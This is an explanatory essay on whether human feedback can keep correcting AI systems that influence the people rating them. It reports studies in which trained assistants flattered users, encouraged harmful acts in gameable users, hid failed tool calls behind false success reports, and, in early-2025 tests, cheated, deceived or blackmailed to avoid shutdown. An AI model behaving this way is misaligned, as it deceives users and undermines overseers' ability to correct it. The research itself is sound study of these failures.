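# When AI systems can influence the human feedback meant to correct them

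## What does human feedback correct, and why might correction be enough?

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgment by a person that developers use to adjust a system, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, a click or a complaint. Nobody can write down in full what makes an answer or a video good, so developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT depend on feedback, as do operators of recommender systems, the software that ranks videos and posts for each user of a platform. A system's *correctors* are the people and organizations whose judgments developers use to adjust it, including users, paid raters, experts, auditors and regulators. The *feedback channel* is the whole path from what a corrector experiences to the signal that changes the system.

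Developers repeat this loop many times. Some researchers expect repeated correction to keep AI systems roughly in line with what people value. Others trust the process less, because the system being corrected also influences what the people correcting it see and think.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An *optimizer* here means a training process and the system it produces, viewed together as something that raises a score. The score is almost always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people value. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of crimes that residents report, an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). At first the count is a fair guide, since it falls when better policing prevents burglaries. Once promotions depend on the count, police have a reason to look for easier ways to lower it. Donald Hobson, a reader who replied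 to Christiano, suggested making the report form longer. Fewer victims would finish it, so the count would drop even though there were as many burglaries as before.

This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to the economist Charles Goodhart (1975) and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how the law operates in training. Early on, outputs with a high proxy score tend to be good. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards unusual outputs. The evaluator saw few examples of these when it learned to score, and superficial signs of quality dominate their scores. The survey uses the term "reward hacking" only for optimization that raises the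 proxy while lowering the true objective.

### How feedback enters an assistant

To build an assistant, developers train a language model first on text and then on examples of good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) break into three steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
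2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into probabilities: a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting far from where it started.

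RLHF uses a reward model because the third step samples far more answers than people could rate. The rater's choice is a proxy for the quality of the answer, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the rater's choice. New ratings can correct a reward model that mispredicts raters, but they do much less to correct a mistake that the raters themselves keep making.

Feedback continues to arrive after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT can supply part of the last signal. Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the new model and runs A/B tests. In these tests, a small number of users get the new version, and the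 company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. User approval can therefore count twice, once in training and again in the decision to launch. It did so in the April 2025 update of GPT‑4o, which the company withdrew within days for sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts support.

### How feedback enters a recommender

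A recommender collects feedback as people use it. The operator logs every click and every minute of watch time, then trains the next version of the ranking on that log. Someone who watches a video to the end is correcting the system, usually without meaning to. Platforms can also survey some users about whether an item was worth their time, but surveys are slower and most people ignore them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that assistant developers have similar incentives to maximize user satisfaction, and expect training practices for assistants to come under the same pressures.

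*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a hypothetical recommender to show what an incomplete proxy leaves out. The recommender's designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of these four quantities to sum to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer scores the system on revenue and engagement quality alone.

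The best feasible mix sets each quantity at 5, for a total value of 20. If no quantity can fall below zero, a system that starts there and maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 on each of those and nothing on diversity or well-being. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more general result. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unscored quantity can fall very low. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much worse.

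### The hopeful argument

The theorem concerns a proxy that nobody changes. In practice developers change proxies all the time, and *continual correction* means repairing the proxy repeatedly as its failures come to light. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

1. When a proxy goes wrong, the failure shows in what the system does.
2. People notice the failure and judge it to be one.
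3. Whoever controls the system uses those judgments to repair the proxy.
4. Repair keeps pace with the optimizer, so that no failure becomes irreversible before the next repair.

If all four hold, no single proxy has to be right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a formal version. At regular intervals, a human looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. Each new proxy scores the system on the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in value per unit of the limited resource. In the recommender example, the scarcest quantity has the highest sensitivity, so once diversity has fallen below revenue, the human adds diversity to the proxy. Close to the current state, a better proxy score then guarantees a better world, and the human can repeat such steps.

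The guarantee holds only if the system meets three conditions. It must not waste resources, because if it might destroy something valuable that the score leaves out for a trivial gain in the score, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with people changing the proxy.

Several well-known researchers and one leading company hold informal versions of this view. The fullest statement on visibility is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. In their example, a robot that is told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" and steals them would immediately be shut down and redesigned. They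 consider systems that merely appear well-behaved an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internals.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025, makes learning from real use company policy. It describes progress towards human-level AI as continuous, so that developers can learn from each deployed system how to make the next one safe, an approach the company calls iterative deployment. The company also cautions against assuming "alignment by default" and says that lessons from earlier models may not carry over to later ones. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection bears on the premise about repair, because noticing a problem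 helps little if the people in charge demand near-certainty before they act.

There is good evidence that developers can repair the failures they find. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several models from early 2025 had cheated on tests or deceived people, and that most were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some additional training data and reinforcement learning prompts. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of what Leike calls agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero in the company's tests. Repairs can also be fairly narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that learns a correction term from human preferences and adds it to a faulty proxy reward. The method keeps the correction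 near zero where the proxy matches human preferences, and elsewhere tends to lower the score of bad behaviour rather than raise the score of good behaviour.

Whether repair keeps pace is partly a quantitative question. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), estimated what periodic retraining of the reward model would buy. If an assistant moves a total distance d from its starting point, in k equal stages with fresh feedback at each, they predict a true score of

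R = d (α − β log d + β log k),

where α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Every doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining leaves the α term alone, and with it any loss that comes simply from selecting hard on a noisy measure. The formula assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

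Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment over four rounds with a small assistant of 410 million parameters. A reward model of 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and much smaller reward models were trained to imitate it. With only one round of feedback, heavy optimization drove the assistant's score from the stand-in rater below zero. When the team collected new comparisons on the assistant's latest answers each round, the score stayed positive, and keeping all the old comparisons too gave the best results. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the assistant from its original state each round also mattered, because assistants that had already over-optimized were hard to correct. This is a problem for the argument that correction might be enough, since developers can't reset the effects a deployed system has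 had on its users.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, an optimist about AI safety, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have so far also been better aligned, but that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He thinks AI has arguably passed the point where human supervision alone could keep it safe. Progress has continued because models show little sign of scheming, so developers can use some models to monitor others. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more confident and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, a figure that Steven Byrnes quotes and disputes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

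### When the system affects its correctors

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts most of this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. If people can see the problems and iterate on them, he writes, they can probably fix them. The danger lies in cases where that loop breaks. It depends on people noticing failures and judging them correctly, and this looks like its most fragile part because the system can influence the people correcting it. Users learn about an assistant's work largely from what the assistant tells them, and a recommender supplies a good part of what its users know and enjoy.

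Both supporting results assume that the corrector's judgment stays fixed. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the human sees the true state of the world at every step, and the human's values never change. The rater in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues is a frozen network, so it applies the same standard in round four as in round one. The results therefore support the claim that repair can keep pace when the corrector's judgment is fixed, but they don't show what happens when it changes.

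In an early statement of the worry, Christiano concedes that correction will work "for a while", as people recognize problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions against manipulation. In time, he argues, the systems become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct, so correcting them also comes to depend on trial and error against some easily measured goal. In his examples, a police force ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures, which gives residents a false sense of security, and legislators undermine the public's ability to perceive problems at all. In his reply on the longer report form, Hobson expected people to catch that trick quickly, and the system to go through many such patches before it found a method nobody would notice. He took this as mostly reassuring, but the search he describes still ends at an undetected method.

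Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. In the discussion below the essay, he says his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a reply there, Carl Shulman doubts that the slow decline is stable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier manipulation. His argument is plausible as long as people still recognize the manipulation as something to undo.

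A system can influence the people who correct it by pleasing them, hiding things from them, or changing what they want. Similarly, police could improve their burglary figures by charming residents at the front desk, losing their paperwork, or persuading them that burglary is a normal part of city life. Each kind of influence calls for a different remedy.

An AI system can influence feedback by pleasing people who could in principle have judged its answers more accurately. An assistant that agrees with a user's politics may get a thumbs-up for agreeing, regardless of the answer's quality. An expert with no stake in the conversation might rate the same answer lower, and so might the user a month later.

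When an AI system hides facts from the person correcting it, that person's standards stay the same, but they have to judge without those facts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that tries to buy a ticket and fails. The user cannot see the failed attempt, so the assistant can earn a good rating by falsely reporting success. If the user could see the booking record, they would correct the rating at once.

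Changing what people want, or *preference shift*, is harder to deal with. If months of recommendations have given someone a taste for angry political videos, that person's clicks and survey answers are sincere and well informed, so more facts will not change them. Researchers would have to compare the person with their earlier self, or with similar people who never used the system, to see a failure, and even then it is unclear whose preferences should count. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and few would call all of that manipulation.

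### What evidence would count

Much of the evidence people cite fits either view. Users become more satisfied and developers find fewer failures if correction works, but also if systems get better at pleasing people and hiding failures. A useful test needs a measure the system cannot easily affect, such as whether the ticket exists or how a comparison group without access to the system fares.

The case that human correction is enough would be stronger if ratings and outside measures kept rising together under heavy optimization. It would also be stronger if ordinary users regularly exposed faults while the faults were small, if repairs survived further training, and if long-term users judged a system's answers much as newcomers do.

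There would be more reason to doubt that human feedback is enough to correct AI systems if ratings rose while outside measures fell, or if serious faults came to light only through accidents, leaks or audits while users remained content. Repairs that made a fault harder to see without making it rarer would be strong evidence, as would lasting shifts in users' preferences that did not appear among people the system doesn't reach.

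The improvement Leike reports falls somewhere between these cases. It was measured by automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result, so it does not depend on pleasing users. But Anthropic also uses the audits to guide its repairs, which makes the audit score another proxy. Leike adds that people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once people cannot.

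## When does training reward influence over the people giving feedback?

A training setup has an *influence incentive* if both doing the task better and changing the people who give feedback raise the score. A system trained this way will influence people only if it is also capable of doing so and training finds the behaviour. Intent is a separate question, so the incentive can exist even if today's assistants have no plan to manipulate anybody.

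### Incentive, capability and intent

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden. For example, a model would do better on its final test by memorizing the answers, but it doesn't learn to do this because developers keep the test out of the training data.

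An AI system's incentive to influence people can change with its capabilities. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system with little power over people gains little by trying to change them, while one that can influence them easily will often gain by doing so. A more persuasive assistant could therefore have an incentive to influence people that its predecessor lacked, even if the developers didn't change the training setup.

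Training can produce a system that influences the people giving feedback without intending to, where intent means reasoning or planning about how a behaviour will affect some objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot claw that researchers trained by repeatedly showing a person two video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, and the claw ended up between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. The system did not need any notion of a human observer. Some movements looked like grasping, people chose those clips, and the algorithm made the movements more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

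Something similar can happen when a system cannot tell which users it is pleasing. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to support simulated users, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from none to half, and the model could not see which users these were. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who is at fault.

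Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault, without naming anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers barely changed that figure, and each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The increase was nearly the same for posters who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The model distinguished the two groups of posters as well as before, but it was more likely to clear everyone.

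When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model targeted users seeking validation. It judged nearly all of them not at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with most other users. The researchers measured behaviour and did not look for goals inside the model, so they cannot rule them out. But a general increase in leniency is enough to explain the results when users' goals were hidden.

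Researchers disagree about whether "manipulation" should require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that without that requirement, a system that once stumbles on a harmful, covert trick while trying random actions would count as manipulative. But requiring intent means having to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do so. One possible test is to alter how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

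Intent matters for correction mainly because it affects what happens after a repair. A system that plans could look for another way to influence feedback as soon as developers block the first, while a system shaped only by selection would need further training to find one. Removing the incentive helps in both cases.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the ban as covering techniques whose "objective or effect" is to materially distort behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, although the European Commission's guidelines on interpreting it are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*.

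### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose an assistant can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer is worth 0.6 to the user, and users give it an average rating of 0.6. The flattering answer is worth 0.4, but users give it an average rating of 0.7. Training on these ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.1, even though it leaves the user 0.2 worse off.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the wrong choice more likely. If individual ratings follow a bell curve around those averages, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher about 59% of the time when developers compare a single rating of each answer. With ten ratings of each, its average is higher about 77% of the time, and with a hundred, about 99%.

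Stronger optimization also makes rewarded influence, such as flattery, more common. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. R is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. If flattery earned 0.1 more reward, an assistant that started out flattering half the time would do so 73% of the time with β = 0.1 and over 99% of the time with β = 0.02.

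*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the ideal case of unlimited rating data and exact optimization, and traces sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. According to the summary of this analysis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), agreement starts to rise, roughly, if the original model's agreeing answers earn more reward on average than its other answers.

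A different kind of feedback can change the outcome. Suppose that a share w of the score comes from a check that the assistant cannot influence and that measures what the answer is really worth. The honest answer still scores 0.6. The flattering answer now scores

0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w,

so the honest answer wins once w exceeds one third. Developers could get the same effect on average by checking a random share w of answers and using the check in place of the rating, provided that the assistant can't tell which answers they will check.

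The share needed, w, depends on how well flattery works. If flattery raises ratings by g and lowers real worth by h, w has to exceed g/(g + h). If an assistant learned to flatter so well that users rated the same poor answer 0.9, the threshold would rise to 60%. A check that was strong enough for one model may therefore be too weak for a later model that flatters better.

### How the time horizon matters

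When people rate each answer immediately, as in the cases so far, training rewards pleasing them and hiding things from them, because both raise the rating right away. It doesn't reward changing what they will want next month. Training on a long-run total, such as all of a user's clicks over a year, does reward that, because changing the user's preferences now can raise many later scores.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with an invented user named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, because the original Bob hates it, and gains 100 points from the new Bob for each later one. Its total is zero after two steps, and from the third step onward it scores higher by changing Bob's preferences.

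The paper also proves a more general result for simple, predictable settings in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person can yield a higher average score per step than the unchanged person ever could, the highest-scoring policy over a long enough horizon always changes the person. Changing the person causes a one-time loss in score, and a longer horizon spreads that loss over more steps.

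Some kinds of influence pay off immediately, so even a very short horizon can reward them. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for the lost trust, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait. Reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a recommender learn strategies that take many steps, such as gradually getting users addicted. In a simulation described in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a recommender learned to polarize users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more often.

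Neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer, so the best horizon can be hard to guess. In one of the 2024 paper's constructed cases, influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less for any shorter or longer horizon. The numbers are invented, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

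### How retraining can bring the long-run incentive back

Even if developers choose a short horizon, the way they train and select models can undo that choice. Krueger and colleagues studied this using the concept of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender can become more accurate by making its readers more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

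One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own past choices. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the score on the next step by one point. The team trained each learner only on its current score, so it should always defect. They didn't want it to cooperate, because cooperation stands for sacrificing some score now to bring about a more rewarding situation later.

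Ordinary training produced defectors, as intended. The team then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although their own training still ignored the future. Learners that happened to cooperate had left themselves in a better position, so they scored well when the outer loop compared and copied learners.

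The incentive can also return without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was again set to ignore the future. It tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating, when scores were higher anyway. This made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

The team then built a toy news recommender, in which showing people articles changed both their interests and how likely they were to come back. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit drift. The team built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can exploit it but gives little evidence of how large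 the effect would be on real platforms.

Companies also run outer loops when they A/B test and repeatedly retrain their systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that this cycle could push recommenders towards long-run manipulation even if each version optimizes only short-term measures.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the argument more precise for one common design. Around 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching over the whole session. It looked only one choice ahead, but the watch time it predicted also depended on later recommendations. An operator who repeatedly deploys such a system, records what happens and updates the predictions is in effect running policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the choices that maximize total watch time over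 the long run.

That result assumes the predictions are good and users' behaviour does not change for other reasons. Real platforms also filter and reorder recommendations. Still, each round of retraining can bring a supposedly short-sighted system closer to the long-run optimum, so developers cannot judge its horizon from a single round.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that improves future conditions leaves the benefit to the next one. In the simple tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour to near its normal level, except in some small populations with very frequent copying. It did not work well in the news recommender.

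### Tracing incentives with causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers can use *causal influence diagrams* to check for an influence incentive before training. The developer draws a point for the system's decision, one for the score and one for each relevant fact about the world, then adds arrows to show what affects what. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that thing and on to the score.

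In their recommender example, the posts that the system shows affect the user's opinions, which affect the user's clicks. Opinions lie on a path from the decision to the score, so the diagram allows an incentive to change them. The system might also benefit if the user had started with different opinions, but no path leads from its decision to those initial opinions, so it has no incentive to control them. Similarly, the flattering answer affects the user's impression of it, which affects the rating. That path exists even when training uses only immediate ratings.

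The diagram also suggests a fix, which is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the score, but showing posts the user would like still does. This works only if the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts. One option is to train the separate model on how people respond to each post seen on its own. Decoupled feedback, in which people judge actions other than the one the system has just taken, is meant to break the path in a different place.

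An arrow in these diagrams means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. To draw a diagram, the developer has to know the causal relationships and decide how to divide them up, which is difficult when, for instance, a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

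The diagrams also leave out side effects. A system could change users' opinions in a way that does nothing for its score, and by this test it would have no incentive to do so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it makes people's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This covers more of the harm, but it requires a clear definition of "doing nothing". For a recommender, that could mean showing random posts, showing posts in order of date, or having no platform at all.

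### Whose preferences should count?

The repair in the diagram uses the user's initial preferences as the standard for judging everything, a choice that has a drawback. In another example from the same 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her later one. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might instead calm her worries about her health until she is content with eating badly.

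Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. In their model, the function that scores the system's actions depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system can change.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the system's actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
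| Initial | The person's at the start | Can trap people in old preferences or make their later selves unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them further, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait and flattery, and makes the system less capable |
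| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The real-time objective can go against what a person wants both before and after the change. In one of the paper's examples, the original person gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them, while the changed person gives it 25 and 20. Both prefer that it do nothing, by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person gives higher scores to everything.

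Scoring an assistant on a person's initial preferences isn't safe either. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. Such an assistant would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

The final objective in the table is the most cautious. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it must pick one that no other policy beats by some of those sets of preferences without being worse by others. The system could help Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher, because every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. It could not help Bob,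 because his two selves disagree about conspiracy theories. The rule protects Bob, but it would also stop many kinds of teaching and therapy that people are later glad to have had.

Carroll and his co-authors argue that even if Bob's scores are accurate, a defender of the real-time objective can claim he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only by assuming that points from the old Bob and the new Bob measure the same thing. The original Bob could insist that conversion deserves −1,000 points rather than −100, and the new Bob could raise his own scores in response. They add that the same numbers can describe a fitness coach nudging a tired person who later enjoys having more energy, which many people would welcome. The formal structure alone does not determine which changes are acceptable.

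They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. But asking people again what they want does not always solve the problem. If the system has converted Bob to conspiracy theories and the developers then retrain it on his preferences, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new training target will accurately record what he now wants.

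## What do models learn when trained on feedback they can manipulate?

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces the behaviour that an influence incentive rewards. They repeatedly trained an ordinary AI assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Many of these users gave *gameable feedback*, which a system can make more positive in ways that don't help the person giving it, or that harm them.

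### Training an assistant on simulated thumbs

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users.
2. A second language model played the users and rated the replies.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
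4. The updated model went into the next round.

The team stopped training when ratings levelled off. They used KTO because it learns from ratings of single answers, which companies usually get from users, rather than from comparisons of two answers. A different algorithm gave similar results in preliminary experiments. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations across 28 variants of four settings.

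In the therapy setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or abusing drugs, and gave better ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them and gave advice on how to do it. In the advice setting, users were undecided about something, such as whether to try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Many more users then went ahead. In the politics setting, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it could infer from a user's question, however extreme. In the booking setting, it learned to hide its failures.

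Before this training, the model was almost entirely harmless, except in some of the advice conversations. The replies that earned the most approval often went directly against its safety training, and KTO does not deliberately search for new strategies, since it learns only from replies the model happens to produce. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

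### How the booking assistant learned to hide errors

In the booking setting, the assistant tries to buy a ticket with a tool, but the purchase fails without the user seeing it. Users tend to give the assistant a poor rating if it mentions the error.

During training, the assistant mentioned errors less and less. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through. At other times it acted as if it had never called the tool, for instance by asking for more details. It also learned to talk users out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

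The false confirmation is the easiest of these to catch, because the traveller will find out that there is no ticket. If asked to rate the assistant at the airport, they would give it a very low rating. But a traveller the assistant has talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking failed, so asking them later might not help.

### Why hidden facts distort ratings

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) mathematically models a person giving feedback who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the system by that belief. In one example, an agent installs software for a user who reads the log. The agent can alter its command to discard any error messages, and the user then has to guess what an empty log means.

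A simplified version shows why hiding errors raises ratings. Suppose the installation works with probability q, and is worth 1 to the user if it works and 0 if it fails. A successful installation and a hidden failure both leave an empty log. A user who sees an empty log thinks the probability that the installation worked is b, and gives it a rating of b.

Suppose the installation works with probability q. An agent that leaves errors visible earns b when it works and 0 when it fails, for an average of qb. An agent that hides errors earns b every time, so hiding increases its average by b(1 − q). If q is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.48 and the one that hides them averages 0.80, although the software works equally often for both.

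Making users more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If users learn that the agent always hides its errors, they might lower b to the true success rate of 0.6. Hiding then earns 0.60, but being open earns only 0.36, because users now doubt honest successes too. Hiding loses its advantage only if users give no credit for an empty log or can tell that the agent has discarded something.

Suspicion also creates a second distortion. Suppose the agent can't hide errors but can fill the log with proof that the installation worked, which users would rather not read. When b is 0.8, this proof raises the average rating by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The agent will therefore add it whenever users lower their ratings for the clutter by less than 0.12, even though the clutter only makes them worse off.

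Lang and colleagues call these distortions deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove, under their assumptions, that if the highest-rated behaviour is not the best one for the user, it must involve at least one of these distortions relative to the best one. Developers who know exactly what correctors could see, and what they assumed about the rest, can sometimes infer from the ratings what the correctors value. In other cases, different values would produce identical ratings, so no amount of that kind of feedback can show which values the correctors hold.

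The theorem describes the highest-scoring behaviour, which training won't necessarily produce. In the booking experiment, training quickly produced a version of deceptive inflation.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Hidden tool calls affect every user equally. But it is unrealistic to assume that everyone in the therapy setting gives gameable feedback, since most people probably wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging them to abuse drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into those who gave gameable feedback and those who gave good ratings for good advice. Background notes suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

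Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes didn't have to mention gullibility, because the model also learned to use other differences between the groups.

Even a small group of gameable users can matter if a model can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply gains g in ratings from a gameable user and loses l from anyone else. A model that cannot tell users apart raises its average rating by giving harmful replies only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so g has to be more than 49 times as large as l. A model that identifies gameable users perfectly can give harmful replies only to them, which raises its average rating whenever g is above zero.

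An imperfect clue about which users are gameable is enough to change the result. If 90% of gameable users and 5% of other users share a trait, about 27% of the people with that trait are gameable, so a harmful reply to them yields a net gain on average once g exceeds about 2.7 times l. An assistant that remembers past conversations could pick up many such clues.

This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the model singled out users seeking validation only when it had information about what they wanted. Paid raters are usually safer in this respect, because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

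### Tests and repairs that missed the problem

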